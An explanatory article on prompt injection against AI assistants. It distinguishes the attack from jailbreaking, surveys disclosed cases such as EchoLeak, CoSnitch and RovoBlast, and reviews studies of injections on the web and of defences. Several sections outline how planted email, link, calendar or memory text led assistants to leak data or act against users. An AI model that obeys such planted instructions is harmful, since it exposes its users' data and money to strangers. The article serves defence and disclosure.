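# Prompt injection in AI assistants: vulnerability disclosure, bug bounties and liability

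## What prompt injection is and how it differs from jailbreaking

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Text from an untrusted source reaches the model, and the model follows it as if it were a legitimate instruction. The attack matters most for AI assistants, products that use a language model to answer a person and may read web pages or that person's files and mail. Some assistants can also act through tools, for instance by sending mail or running code, and these are usually called agents. A successful injection can make an assistant leak its user's data or take actions the user never asked for.

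According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*, the company privately reported the flaw now called prompt injection to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. That September, Riley Goodside showed publicly that GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, would abandon a translation task when the text to be translated contained an order to do something else. A day later, the programmer Simon Willison named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He argued that it was a security problem because companies were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed.

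In those first examples, the attacker was also the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that someone with no access to another person's assistant could attack it by putting text in a web page or email that the assistant might later retrieve. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chat, among other systems.

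### One stream of text

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly computes a likely next token. It has no separate input for commands, so the software around the model has to put everything into that one sequence.

The model's input begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model what product it is part of, how to behave and which tools it can use. The earlier conversation and the user's latest request follow. If the request calls for outside material, the model produces a tool call, and the software carries it out and adds the result (a web page, a file, a batch of emails) to the end of the input. The model then runs again on the longer text. An agent may repeat this loop dozens of times in one task, and each round can bring in more text written by people unknown to both the vendor and the user.

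Role tags in the sequence mark which text is the system prompt, which is the user's message and which came from a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended order of authority: system prompts outrank user messages, and the model should treat tool output as information, never as commands. But the tags are only more tokens, and nothing inside the model enforces them the way an operating system's permission check stops a program from opening a protected file. The model follows the order of authority only because it was trained to, and it can fail to do so.

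Ye and colleagues measured how weak the habit can be. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the probes could learn only the trace each tag leaves. The researchers then tried the probes on a short conversation about gardening. With correct tags, the passages in which the model reasoned to itself registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85 per cent. With every tag removed, the average was still 83 per cent, so the style of the writing was enough to make them register as reasoning.

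When a text's tag and style disagreed, the models tended to classify it by style. In one model, text that sounded like a user but was tagged as tool output registered as user text with a probability of 87.6 per cent and as tool output with a probability of 9.3 per cent. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with this confusion, from 2 per cent where it was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest. Probes need access to a model's internals, which outsiders have only for models with published weights, so the evidence for this explanation in closed commercial models comes from their outward behaviour.

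Training has made recent models much better at resisting prompt injection. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, reports a public challenge in which about 6,000 emails failed to get a secret out of a test assistant, though he adds that this doesn't guarantee a more skilled attacker would fail. Whether better training can ever solve the problem is disputed.

### A planted instruction in a mailbox

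Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise their unread mail. One message, from a stranger, contains a sentence asking the assistant to do something the employee has not requested. The employee may never see that sentence, because a sender can hide text from human readers while keeping it legible to software.

The software fetches the messages and appends all twenty to the sequence, after the system prompt and the request for a summary. The model should then treat the stranger's sentence as one more thing to summarise, and perhaps warn the employee about it. If the model follows the sentence instead, the damage depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant that can only write summaries will produce a false or slanted one, but one that can also search the whole mailbox and send messages might find a confidential document and mail it to the stranger. The employee has done nothing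 careless in either case, and may see a normal summary at the end.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, boiled the data-theft version down to three conditions:

1. the assistant has access to private data;
2. it takes in untrusted content, meaning anything an attacker could have written;
3. it has some way to send data out.

A mail assistant can meet all three conditions with one tool, because an email account holds private messages, accepts text from anyone who knows the address, and can send mail. If any one condition is missing, this theft fails because there is nothing worth stealing, no way for the stranger's text to get in, or no way for the data to get out. The third condition is the easiest to overlook. Even a tool that only loads web pages can meet it, because loading a page sends a request to somebody's server, and that request can carry information.

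The three conditions cover only data theft, so they miss an agent that deletes its user's files on a stranger's instruction. Meta's "Rule of Two", from October 2025, therefore widens the third condition to any ability to communicate externally or change state, and advises that an unsupervised agent should combine at most two of the three within a session. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a running series of posts, welcomed the rule but pointed out that two conditions may be enough for harm, since an agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do damage without touching any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second condition was meant to include every sensitive system, private or not. Meta also changed its label for the two-condition combinations from "safe" to "lower risk".

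### Who writes the text and who bears the harm

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" for the same thing, but the two can be told apart fairly well by who wrote the text and who is harmed if the attack works.

| | Who writes the text | What it tries to override | Who usually bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The assistant's own user | The instructions that the product's builder placed before the user's message | The company behind the product |
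| Indirect prompt injection | Someone other than the user | The user's request and the builder's instructions | The user, the user's employer, or people whose data the assistant can reach |
| Jailbreak | The assistant's own user | The provider's rules on what the model may produce | The provider's reputation, or outsiders if the output helps someone do damage |

Published definitions of prompt injection and jailbreaking differ. OWASP's *LLM01*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, treats direct injection and jailbreaking as the same thing. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, puts both under direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the primary user, and reserves "jailbreak" for attempts to get round restrictions on output. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* defines jailbreaking by its result, so it also includes altering a model's weights to remove its safety behaviour, which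 involves no prompt. Blue41, a group at KU Leuven, has probably the neatest definition, which is that jailbreaking is a goal and prompt injection is a method. This explains why the two overlap, since an attacker can use injected text to jailbreak a model. But it leaves out the victim, who matters a good deal for disclosure and liability.

Willison, who has spent years trying to keep the terms separate, observes that developers who take prompt injection to mean jailbreaking tend to dismiss it because they don't see a chatbot embarrassing its vendor as their problem. They may also buy the wrong protection. A filter trained on jailbreak attempts checks for requests for forbidden material, so it may miss a planted request to forward a sales report, which is wrong only because of who is making it.

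A stranger's instruction can also reach the assistant when a user copies part of a document and pastes it in with a question. Greshake and colleagues describe an early case, in which a website could insert an instruction into text that visitors copied from it. This is direct injection if classified by route, because the text arrives in the user's own message, but indirect if classified by authorship and harm, because a stranger wrote the instruction and the user stands to lose. NIST's wording also supports calling it indirect, since the attacker is not the primary user. Authorship seems the better test, but the route still matters because pasted text sits under the user's tag and carries the user's full authority. Even a model that respected every tag perfectly would treat it as the user's own words. If the user knows what the passage does and pastes it to make the model break its rules,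 the same words are a jailbreak.

Two further cases help clarify what counts as prompt injection. In 2024 a developer's demonstration chatbot, asked about the meaning of life, answered in the character of a gerbil. It had retrieved release notes for one of Willison's programs, which included a sample prompt about a gerbil. Willison called this an accidental indirect injection, because the mechanism was the same but there was no attacker. In August 2026 he covered an attack in which a coding agent ran malicious code from an archive it had downloaded. A reader pointed out that the model had never followed a planted instruction, and Willison agreed that this was a "confused environment attack" rather than prompt injection.

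### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison took the name from SQL injection, a flaw that has affected websites for nearly thirty years. Programs use SQL to query databases. If a program builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL where a name should go and make the database delete or reveal its records. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a placeholder and passes the input separately, so the database always treats the input as a value for that placeholder.

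In 2022 Willison hoped that language models might get separate fields for instructions and data. One variant of GPT-3 already had two such fields, but it still followed commands in the data field. By April 2023 he had added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to implement on the current architecture.

In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier compares prompt injection to an old telephone flaw. In the 1960s, AT&T sent switching commands over the same line as callers' voices, so people could make free calls by whistling a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but this kind of attack remained possible until a new signalling standard in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel. Schneier doubts that current language models can separate commands from data in this way,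 because their usefulness comes from letting the text they process change what they do.

NIST also compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, because data and instructions do not reach the model through separate channels. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers the comparison dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, argues that a database engine handles instructions and data differently, and that parameterised queries enforce this difference where careless programs blur it. A language model has no such difference to enforce, he says, because "there is only ever 'next token'". He worries that security staff who know web applications will hear "injection", assume that a proper fix exists, and build accordingly.

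David C prefers to compare prompt injection to an older class of flaw, the confused deputy, in which someone without privileges tricks a program that has them into using them on his behalf. Designers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", so they should assume that it will sometimes be confused and limit what it can do when it is. He also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites already relied on SQL and few had protected themselves. Companies are now rushing to put language models into products in a similar way.

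NIST and David C disagree less than it appears, because both start from the missing separation between instruction and data. NIST's remark is about the cause of the problem, and the comparison is a fair first explanation of that. David C's warning is that the comparison is a poor guide to a fix.

### The parties and the vocabulary of software security

In the mailbox story, the attacker is the stranger who wrote the planted sentence, and the user is the employee. The deployer is the organisation that put the assistant to use for its staff or customers, in this case the employer. The vendor is the company that offers the assistant. The model provider is the company that makes the language model inside it, and may also be the vendor. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while Bing's chat in 2023 was a Microsoft product running on OpenAI's GPT-4. A researcher looks for such flaws to report them. Other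 people can also be affected, such as the employee's correspondents, whose letters may leak although they never chose to use an assistant.

These parties argue about their obligations in terms developed for conventional software, where a flaw often sits in a particular piece of code and behaves the same way each time. Some of these terms fit prompt injection poorly, because a model may follow a planted instruction on one run and ignore it on the next.

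- A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that an attacker can use to break its security.
- A patch is a change to the product that is supposed to remove the weakness.
- An advisory is a vendor's public notice that a flaw exists, whom it affects and what to do about it.
- A CVE identifier is a public catalogue number for one known vulnerability.
- A CVSS score rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10.
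- Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately first and publishing after the vendor has had time to act; Preamble's private report to OpenAI in May 2022, which the company later made public, is an early example for prompt injection.
- A bug bounty is a programme that pays outside researchers for reports that meet its rules.

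## How assistants have been made to leak data or act against users

Researchers have used planted text to make Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and other assistants leak private data or work against the people using them. Reports of these attacks often blur three claims that need different evidence:

- A demonstration is an attack that researchers carry out on accounts they control, to prove that it works.
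- An exposure is a period in which real users could have suffered the attack, because the product they were using had the flaw.
- An incident is an attack that harmed someone, for instance because a stranger got hold of the data or the money.

A demonstration on a product that people already use is good evidence that those users are vulnerable, since the researchers' accounts normally run on the same service. It is not evidence that anyone has been attacked, which requires something more, such as a victim, a log entry or stolen data that has turned up somewhere.

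Reports on ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT, differ on whether it was used to steal data. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* presents it as a finding by the security company Radware, which reported it to OpenAI in September 2025. OpenAI patched it in mid-December. The OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, has a machine-written summary that says data thefts "had already occurred" by then but names no victim. The summary probably misreports Radware's demonstration as a theft, or repeats a general warning, which eWeek also quotes, that attackers are "already exploiting" the blind spot in question.

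### EchoLeak

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant Microsoft sells to organisations for use with their mail and documents. Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, found that a stranger could steal an organisation's data by sending a single email to one employee.

Before Copilot answers a question, the software around it searches the employee's mail and files for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The attacker's email could sit in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question. If the search picked up that email, the planted text went into the model's input along with the genuine material. The planted text was an instruction to take the most sensitive information in that input and send it to a server the attacker controlled. Copilot could also leave the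 email out of the sources it showed, so the employee had little chance of noticing.

Aim Labs called this a zero-click attack because the victim did not have to click on anything or make a mistake. Someone did have to ask Copilot a question, but that is ordinary use of the product. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack could extract any data in Copilot's context, meaning everything the software had put into the model's input, including retrieved documents and earlier messages in the conversation. All three of Willison's conditions for data theft were present.

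Microsoft had protected Copilot with a filter for planted instructions and restrictions on where Copilot's answers could send data, but the researchers got past each of them. *EchoLeak*, an academic case study by Reddy and Gujral, describes an attack that needed several such bypasses in a row, but that an outsider could start with one email and no login.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised the patch in May. It became public on 11 June, when Aim Labs published its findings and Microsoft issued an advisory calling it "AI command injection". According to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, the flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10, and customers did not need to do anything to get the fix.

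The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak maliciously. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI* attributes to Microsoft the stronger claim that attackers did not access sensitive user data. Either way, EchoLeak left users exposed for at least four months, with no known incident. Reddy and Gujral's subtitle calls it a "real-world" exploit, which is easy to misread because the product was real but the only known attackers were the researchers who demonstrated the flaw.

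Aim Labs also presented EchoLeak as the first zero-click vulnerability in an AI product. It coined the term "LLM scope violation" for the way an outsider's email could draw on the rest of the model's input. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, doubted that the pattern was new or needed its own name. He considered EchoLeak an extended version of attacks he had already seen in a dozen products.

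### Three attacks that began with a link

In 2026 the data-security company Varonis published several attacks that needed only one click from the user. Some assistants let a link open a chat with a question already filled in, which is useful for sharing a search. Varonis found that an attacker could put a harmful request in such a link, and the assistant would treat it as the user's own, as it does with pasted text, and carry it out.

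Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on the enterprise search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Clicking a link to a genuine Microsoft address could make Copilot search the victim's mail, calendar and company files and send what it found to an attacker. The attack combined an injected request with two conventional web vulnerabilities to get the data out. Copilot works with the user's own permissions, so the attack could expose anything the user could read. Varonis gives salary information and acquisition plans as examples. The published test took only the subject line of an email, which can still be serious because some services put login codes there.

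Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers in early June 2026. ThreatCluster's *Researchers Reveal One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Data*, a digest of security news, reports that nobody had seen the flaw used in a real attack. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated it critical but gave it a CVSS score of only 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

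Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes attacks on the consumer version of Copilot, which people can connect to Gmail, Google Drive and other accounts. In one, the researchers got Copilot to retrieve an email's text, including a password, from a connected inbox. A longer-lasting attack began when a user asked Copilot to summarise a web page. Hidden text on the page could add an instruction to Copilot's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. The instruction stayed there until the user found and deleted it, even if they changed their password. In one test, the researchers planted a note that a known vulnerability posed no risk. A false note like that could mislead a user for months without any data leaving the account.

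Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped patches on 18 August 2026. The fix took about eight months, roughly twice as long as the one for EchoLeak. The United Nations University (UNU) lists the vulnerability as CVE-2026-24301, with a CVSS score of 8.8.

Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) reports that one click was usually enough to make Rovo, Atlassian's assistant, collect internal data and send it out through a built-in agent meant for web research. Rovo can read the internal documents companies store in Confluence and the work they track in Jira, as well as connected services such as Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. The researchers tried the attack with Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint content that included personal data.

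Varonis writes that Atlassian fixed the flaw before the findings came out in August 2026. Atlassian's statement in SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data* does not mention a completed fix. The company said it was working with customers on protective controls and called this "an ongoing and evolving responsibility". It also compared the attack to phishing and advised customers to check that content comes from a trusted source. Both accounts could be true if Atlassian closed the route Varonis had used and considers prompt injection in general to be unfinished work. But a customer who read only the statement could not have told whether RovoBlast still worked.

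*Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?*, an article on Atlassian's community site, where both users and staff can post, gives the short answer "No". It argues that Rovo filters content and applies Atlassian's controls before anything reaches the model. RovoBlast used a link, so it doesn't directly refute a claim about files. But the "No" is hard to reconcile with Atlassian's own description of prompt injection as a class of attack that affects AI systems across the industry.

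### A channel between ChatGPT accounts

On 8 September 2026, researchers at the security company Check Point described a way to attack ChatGPT that combined prompt injection with a flaw in OpenAI's infrastructure. ChatGPT runs code in containers, isolated workspaces that should not be able to exchange data with other users' containers. The researchers found that containers from different accounts could leave data for one another through a shared internal service.

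eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) describes three ways the planted instruction could reach a victim. The victim could paste a stranger's prompt, open a shared conversation that contained the instruction, or use a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT configured by someone else) with the instruction in its settings. When the victim then sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it normally and also carried out the attacker's hidden task. In the demonstration, it fetched email from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's ChatGPT account. How much an attacker could have taken depended on which services the victim had connected.

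OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the internal service involved, and the channel no longer worked by the time Check Point finished its report. The shutdown stopped data from leaving through that channel but did not itself make the model ignore planted instructions. Check Point warned that other assistants might have similar weaknesses.

TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a demonstration, though its headline sounds like an account of an incident. The article says readers will probably never suffer this attack through ChatGPT.

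### Lights, shutters and a two-cent transfer

An assistant can also harm its user without leaking anything. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair planted instructions in a Google Calendar invitation. Gemini read the invitation when the user asked about upcoming events, and later switched off lights, opened shutters and turned on a boiler in a flat in Tel Aviv. The researchers told Google in February 2025, six months before they published. Google said it had introduced several protections and that nobody had used the attack maliciously.

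*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an attack that could turn a bank's assistant against its customers for €0.02. The attacker sends the victim that amount and writes instructions in the description of the transfer. When the victim asks the assistant in the banking app for an overview of recent transactions, it has to read the description to answer, and it delivers a personalised phishing message. The message appears inside the bank's own app, so it may escape the suspicion people learn to have of emails that claim to come from their bank.

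Vissers and Van hamme are from Blue41, which found the flaw while testing Bunq's assistant and has an interest in advertising its work. They describe a demonstration and give no indication that a criminal tried the attack on any of Bunq's more than 20 million customers.

### How long users were exposed

The researchers ran all these demonstrations on services already open to customers, except for the Bunq test, which is known only from the testers' account. Customers of those services were therefore exposed to the same flaws, and the dates below show how long each exposure is known to have lasted.

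| Case | What the victim had to do | Flaw reported | Fix | Malicious use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Ask Copilot a work question | January 2025 | May 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
| Calendar invitation | Ask Gemini about upcoming events | February 2025 | Protections in place by August 2025 | None, according to Google |
| SearchLeak | Click a link | Before June 2026 | Early June 2026 | None observed |
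| CoSnitch | Click a link or have a page summarised | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | No evidence, according to Varonis |
| RovoBlast | Click a link | Before August 2026 | Before 7 August 2026, according to Varonis | None reported |
| ChatGPT channel | Let in a stranger's prompt, then send a message | Before September 2026 | Before 8 September 2026 | None reported |

These exposures probably lasted longer than the dates suggest, because a flaw exists before anyone reports it. Some also continue after the flaw is published. Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's AI company, was still leaking data in August 2026 through a flaw reported in June, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

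The entries in the last column may be unreliable. The vendor usually knows best whether anyone exploited a flaw, because it runs the assistant on its servers and holds the records. But outsiders cannot check those records, and the vendor has an interest in reporting no abuse. The researchers who found the flaw have less to lose by reporting abuse, but they see much less of what happened.

Varonis says the CoSnitch attack leaves few traces. The outgoing request that carried the stolen data looked like any other request Copilot makes when it summarises a web page, and the change to Copilot's memory produced no log entry that ordinary security software would flag. If that is right, Varonis's statement that it has seen no exploitation is only weak evidence that there was none.

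### Planted instructions on the public web

Researchers can also study real attacks by searching for the planted text itself. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. That half contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They added about 3,300 items from Censys and Shodan, which scan the internet for reachable machines.

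The researchers first compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and searched for all of them, which produced 31,206 matches. Many were harmless, since tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers therefore sorted the matches into groups and used the surrounding text to judge whether each one worked as an instruction to an AI system or merely discussed such instructions. They confirmed 15,387 as instructions.

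The researchers counted every match in an HTTP header (the technical information a server sends along with a page) as genuine and reviewed other matches differently. The header rule is reasonable because such phrases are unlikely to end up there by accident, but it accounts for about half of the confirmed cases.

In the Common Crawl data alone, the team confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. In the full collection, 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the injections. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, two thirds already contained an injection then. About 87 per cent of the injections were invisible to human visitors.

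Most of them had little to do with stealing data:

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Replace its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or the system prompt | 13 |

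The numbers add up to more than the total because one injection could have several aims. Of the 13 attempts to extract information, nine targeted the system prompt and only four targeted other secrets.

Site operators had placed 78 per cent of the injections themselves, and the most common targets were crawlers that collect web text. Much of this looks like a dispute between website owners and the companies that scrape their pages. Khodayari and colleagues classify attempts to make a model produce nonsense as offensive and copyright notices as defensive, but an owner might use either to keep scrapers away. A user whose assistant visits such a page may get a useless answer, which is much less serious than EchoLeak.

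The injections that do threaten users are mostly attempts to mislead. Some pages contained instructions to treat them as the only authoritative source or to write only a positive review, and 48 injections promoted a job candidate to software that screens applications. Another 157 tried to make the assistant run system commands, including ones that delete files or database tables. These are a threat only if the assistant can run commands.

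#### How often the injections worked

The researchers then tested 100 of these injections on 13 models. Each model had to summarise the page containing the injection, and received the page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. The model followed the planted instruction in 81 of these runs, or 1.6 per cent. The rate was 4.2 per cent for small models and 0.6 per cent for closed commercial ones.

The format of the page greatly affected how often models followed the injections. Small models followed 8 per cent of them when they received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. All the models together followed only 0.2 per cent when they received the server's complete response. However, a quarter of those runs ended in an error, usually because the input was too long for the model, so the low figure makes this format look safer than it was.

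The closed models pointed out a planted instruction in a quarter of their runs, but in six cases a model warned about the instruction and followed it anyway.

These rates cover only ordinary, mostly crude injections and a single task, so they don't show how an attack tailored to a particular assistant would fare, or what an agent with tools would do after following the text. The count of injections is also a minimum, because the search could miss text in languages other than English, unusual wording and instructions in images, and a site could show its injection only to AI visitors. The largest gap is private content. EchoLeak relied on an email and the Bunq attack relied on a bank transfer, neither of which would appear in a public web archive.

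Google searched Common Crawl too, and had the same problem with false matches. It left social media for a later study. According to SecurityWeek, Google's researchers found pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search-engine optimisation, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks. A passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports a small number of attempts to make an AI send out data, and few that used the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025. Google concluded that attackers had not yet used that research on a large scale.

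However, malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a Google figure cited by Khodayari and colleagues. Google did not estimate how common they were on the web as a whole, so this could be a rise from a very low level.

### Attacks by email and confirmed losses

Criminals have also begun to put injections in email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a phishing campaign that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. The message looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain. It had a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for any assistant that summarised the inbox. If an employee overlooked the email, the assistant might draw their attention to it by presenting it as legitimate or urgent.

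Here criminals used the Bunq idea, making a fraud more credible by having the assistant present it. Barracuda also described an invoice email in which hidden text told the assistant to add a false priority item to its summary, a change to a supplier's payment details. Barracuda, which sells email security, did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino's article does not report how many assistants followed the instructions or whether anyone lost money. The campaign is evidence that real attackers are trying prompt injection, which the researchers' demonstrations could not provide, but it is not a confirmed incident.

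Confirmed losses are much harder to find than demonstrations or attempts. The published accounts of EchoLeak, SearchLeak, CoSnitch, RovoBlast and the ChatGPT channel name no person or company whose data reached a criminal. Some losses may be hard to recognise as prompt injection. An employee who pays a false invoice after reading a doctored summary would probably report invoice fraud, and might never learn that the assistant was involved.

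## What it means to fix a prompt injection

A vendor that says it has fixed a prompt injection may mean any of four things. In the mailbox example, where a stranger's email asks an assistant to find a confidential document and forward it, the vendor could:

- block the wording, by adding a filter that recognises the stranger's sentence;
- close the route, by stopping the assistant from mailing documents to unknown addresses;
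- train the model to resist such requests more often;
- redesign the product so that a model that does obey the stranger can do little harm.

Blocking a specific wording may not stop an attacker who rephrases it. Closing an attack route stops every wording that relies on it but leaves other routes open. Training the model to resist injections makes many attacks less likely to succeed, though still possible. Redesigning the system limits the damage from a successful injection but leaves the model as easy to fool as before.

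### Filters and closed routes

Filters are still worth having, because a few templates account for most of the injections on the public web. They do much worse when an attack reads like ordinary correspondence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested two of Meta's filters on 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed by one clause, which in one version claimed an authority to act that the user had never given. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was harsh, because a filter that sees only the email cannot know what the user has authorised, but such filters normally work without that information.

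Closing a route that data can leak through gives a firmer guarantee because ordinary code enforces the closure. OpenAI did this when it shut down the internal service that had carried data between ChatGPT accounts. But the guarantee covers only the closed route. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025, and a year later Varonis had found another way to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compared nine set-ups in more than 20,000 attacks. An automated attacker posed as a user and tried to extract three secrets from a model's system prompt, adapting to the replies it got. This is direct injection, but it is a useful test of how defences hold up against a persistent attacker. The attacker made ten attempts per round. Screening incoming messages failed at round 39, and the most durable of the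 defences that relied on the model held until round 277. The only set-ups that never leaked, even over 15,000 attempts, were those that checked outgoing text and blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers detected leaks by searching replies for the secrets and for phrases from the system prompt, which is much the same test the filter uses, so a disguised secret could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. The method also needs a list of what to protect, and nobody has such a list for the contents of a mailbox. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells a tool they recommend for verifying defences.

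The paper concludes that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but one of its results is more encouraging. With all the defences except the outgoing check in place, 5,000 attempts produced 23 leaks, none of which revealed more than a fragment.

### Training the model to resist

The best public evidence on how well models resist prompt injection comes from a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, which the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The participants planted text in material that an agent would read during a task such as sorting email or reviewing code. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried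 out a specified harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3 per cent of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Differences in general ability explain little of this variation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, but participants succeeded against Kimi K2 in only 4.8 per cent of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think the way a company trains its models matters more.

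Training can also make a vendor's models more resistant from one generation to the next. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But no model in the competition was immune. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results.

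Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. However, the rates average all attempts, including those by beginners, and a few skilled participants produced a large share of the successes. A skilled attacker with the same information would probably do better than average.

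Training a model against one kind of attack may not protect it from another, and can make it more vulnerable. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared a Llama model with a version that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. The user had asked only for a summary, so neither should have sent any email. When an incoming message falsely claimed authority, the original model sent one in 54 per cent of cases and the trained version in 88 per cent. The trained version also flagged fewer injections when the user asked for warnings (55 per cent, against 90 per cent for the original). This is one model and one training method, so it's weak evidence about commercial assistants. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, also reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of successful attacks may be mostly one attack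 repeated.

### Redesigning the product

A redesign starts from the assumption that the model will sometimes follow planted text. The software around the model might withhold certain tools, or take an important value, such as the recipient of a payment, only from a trusted source. These restrictions can guarantee the behavior that the software controls, but they can also make the assistant less useful, because it often needs to act on what it reads.

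*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) measured this drawback. The researchers, mostly from Amazon, built 90 cases in which planted content tampers with the task the user requested. Most earlier tests had tried to replace that task with another. In one case, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence is written to make the agent pay $1,074.99. The agent settles the dispute as requested but gets the amount wrong.

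They ran five models with no defence and with seven different ones:

| Defence, in outline | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Mark outside text as outside text | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Repeat the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Detect and remove suspected injections | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Detect and remove, and check actions against a plan | 7.0% | 88.9% |
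| Restrict tool calls by a written policy | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| Require supporting evidence for actions that change something | 9.8% | 78.9% |
| Accept key values only from trusted sources | 1.3% | 13.3% |

The policy on tool calls hardly helped because the attacks used tools the agent needed. An agent settling a dispute must be able to issue refunds, so a rule that permits refunds will permit an inflated one unless it also limits the amount.

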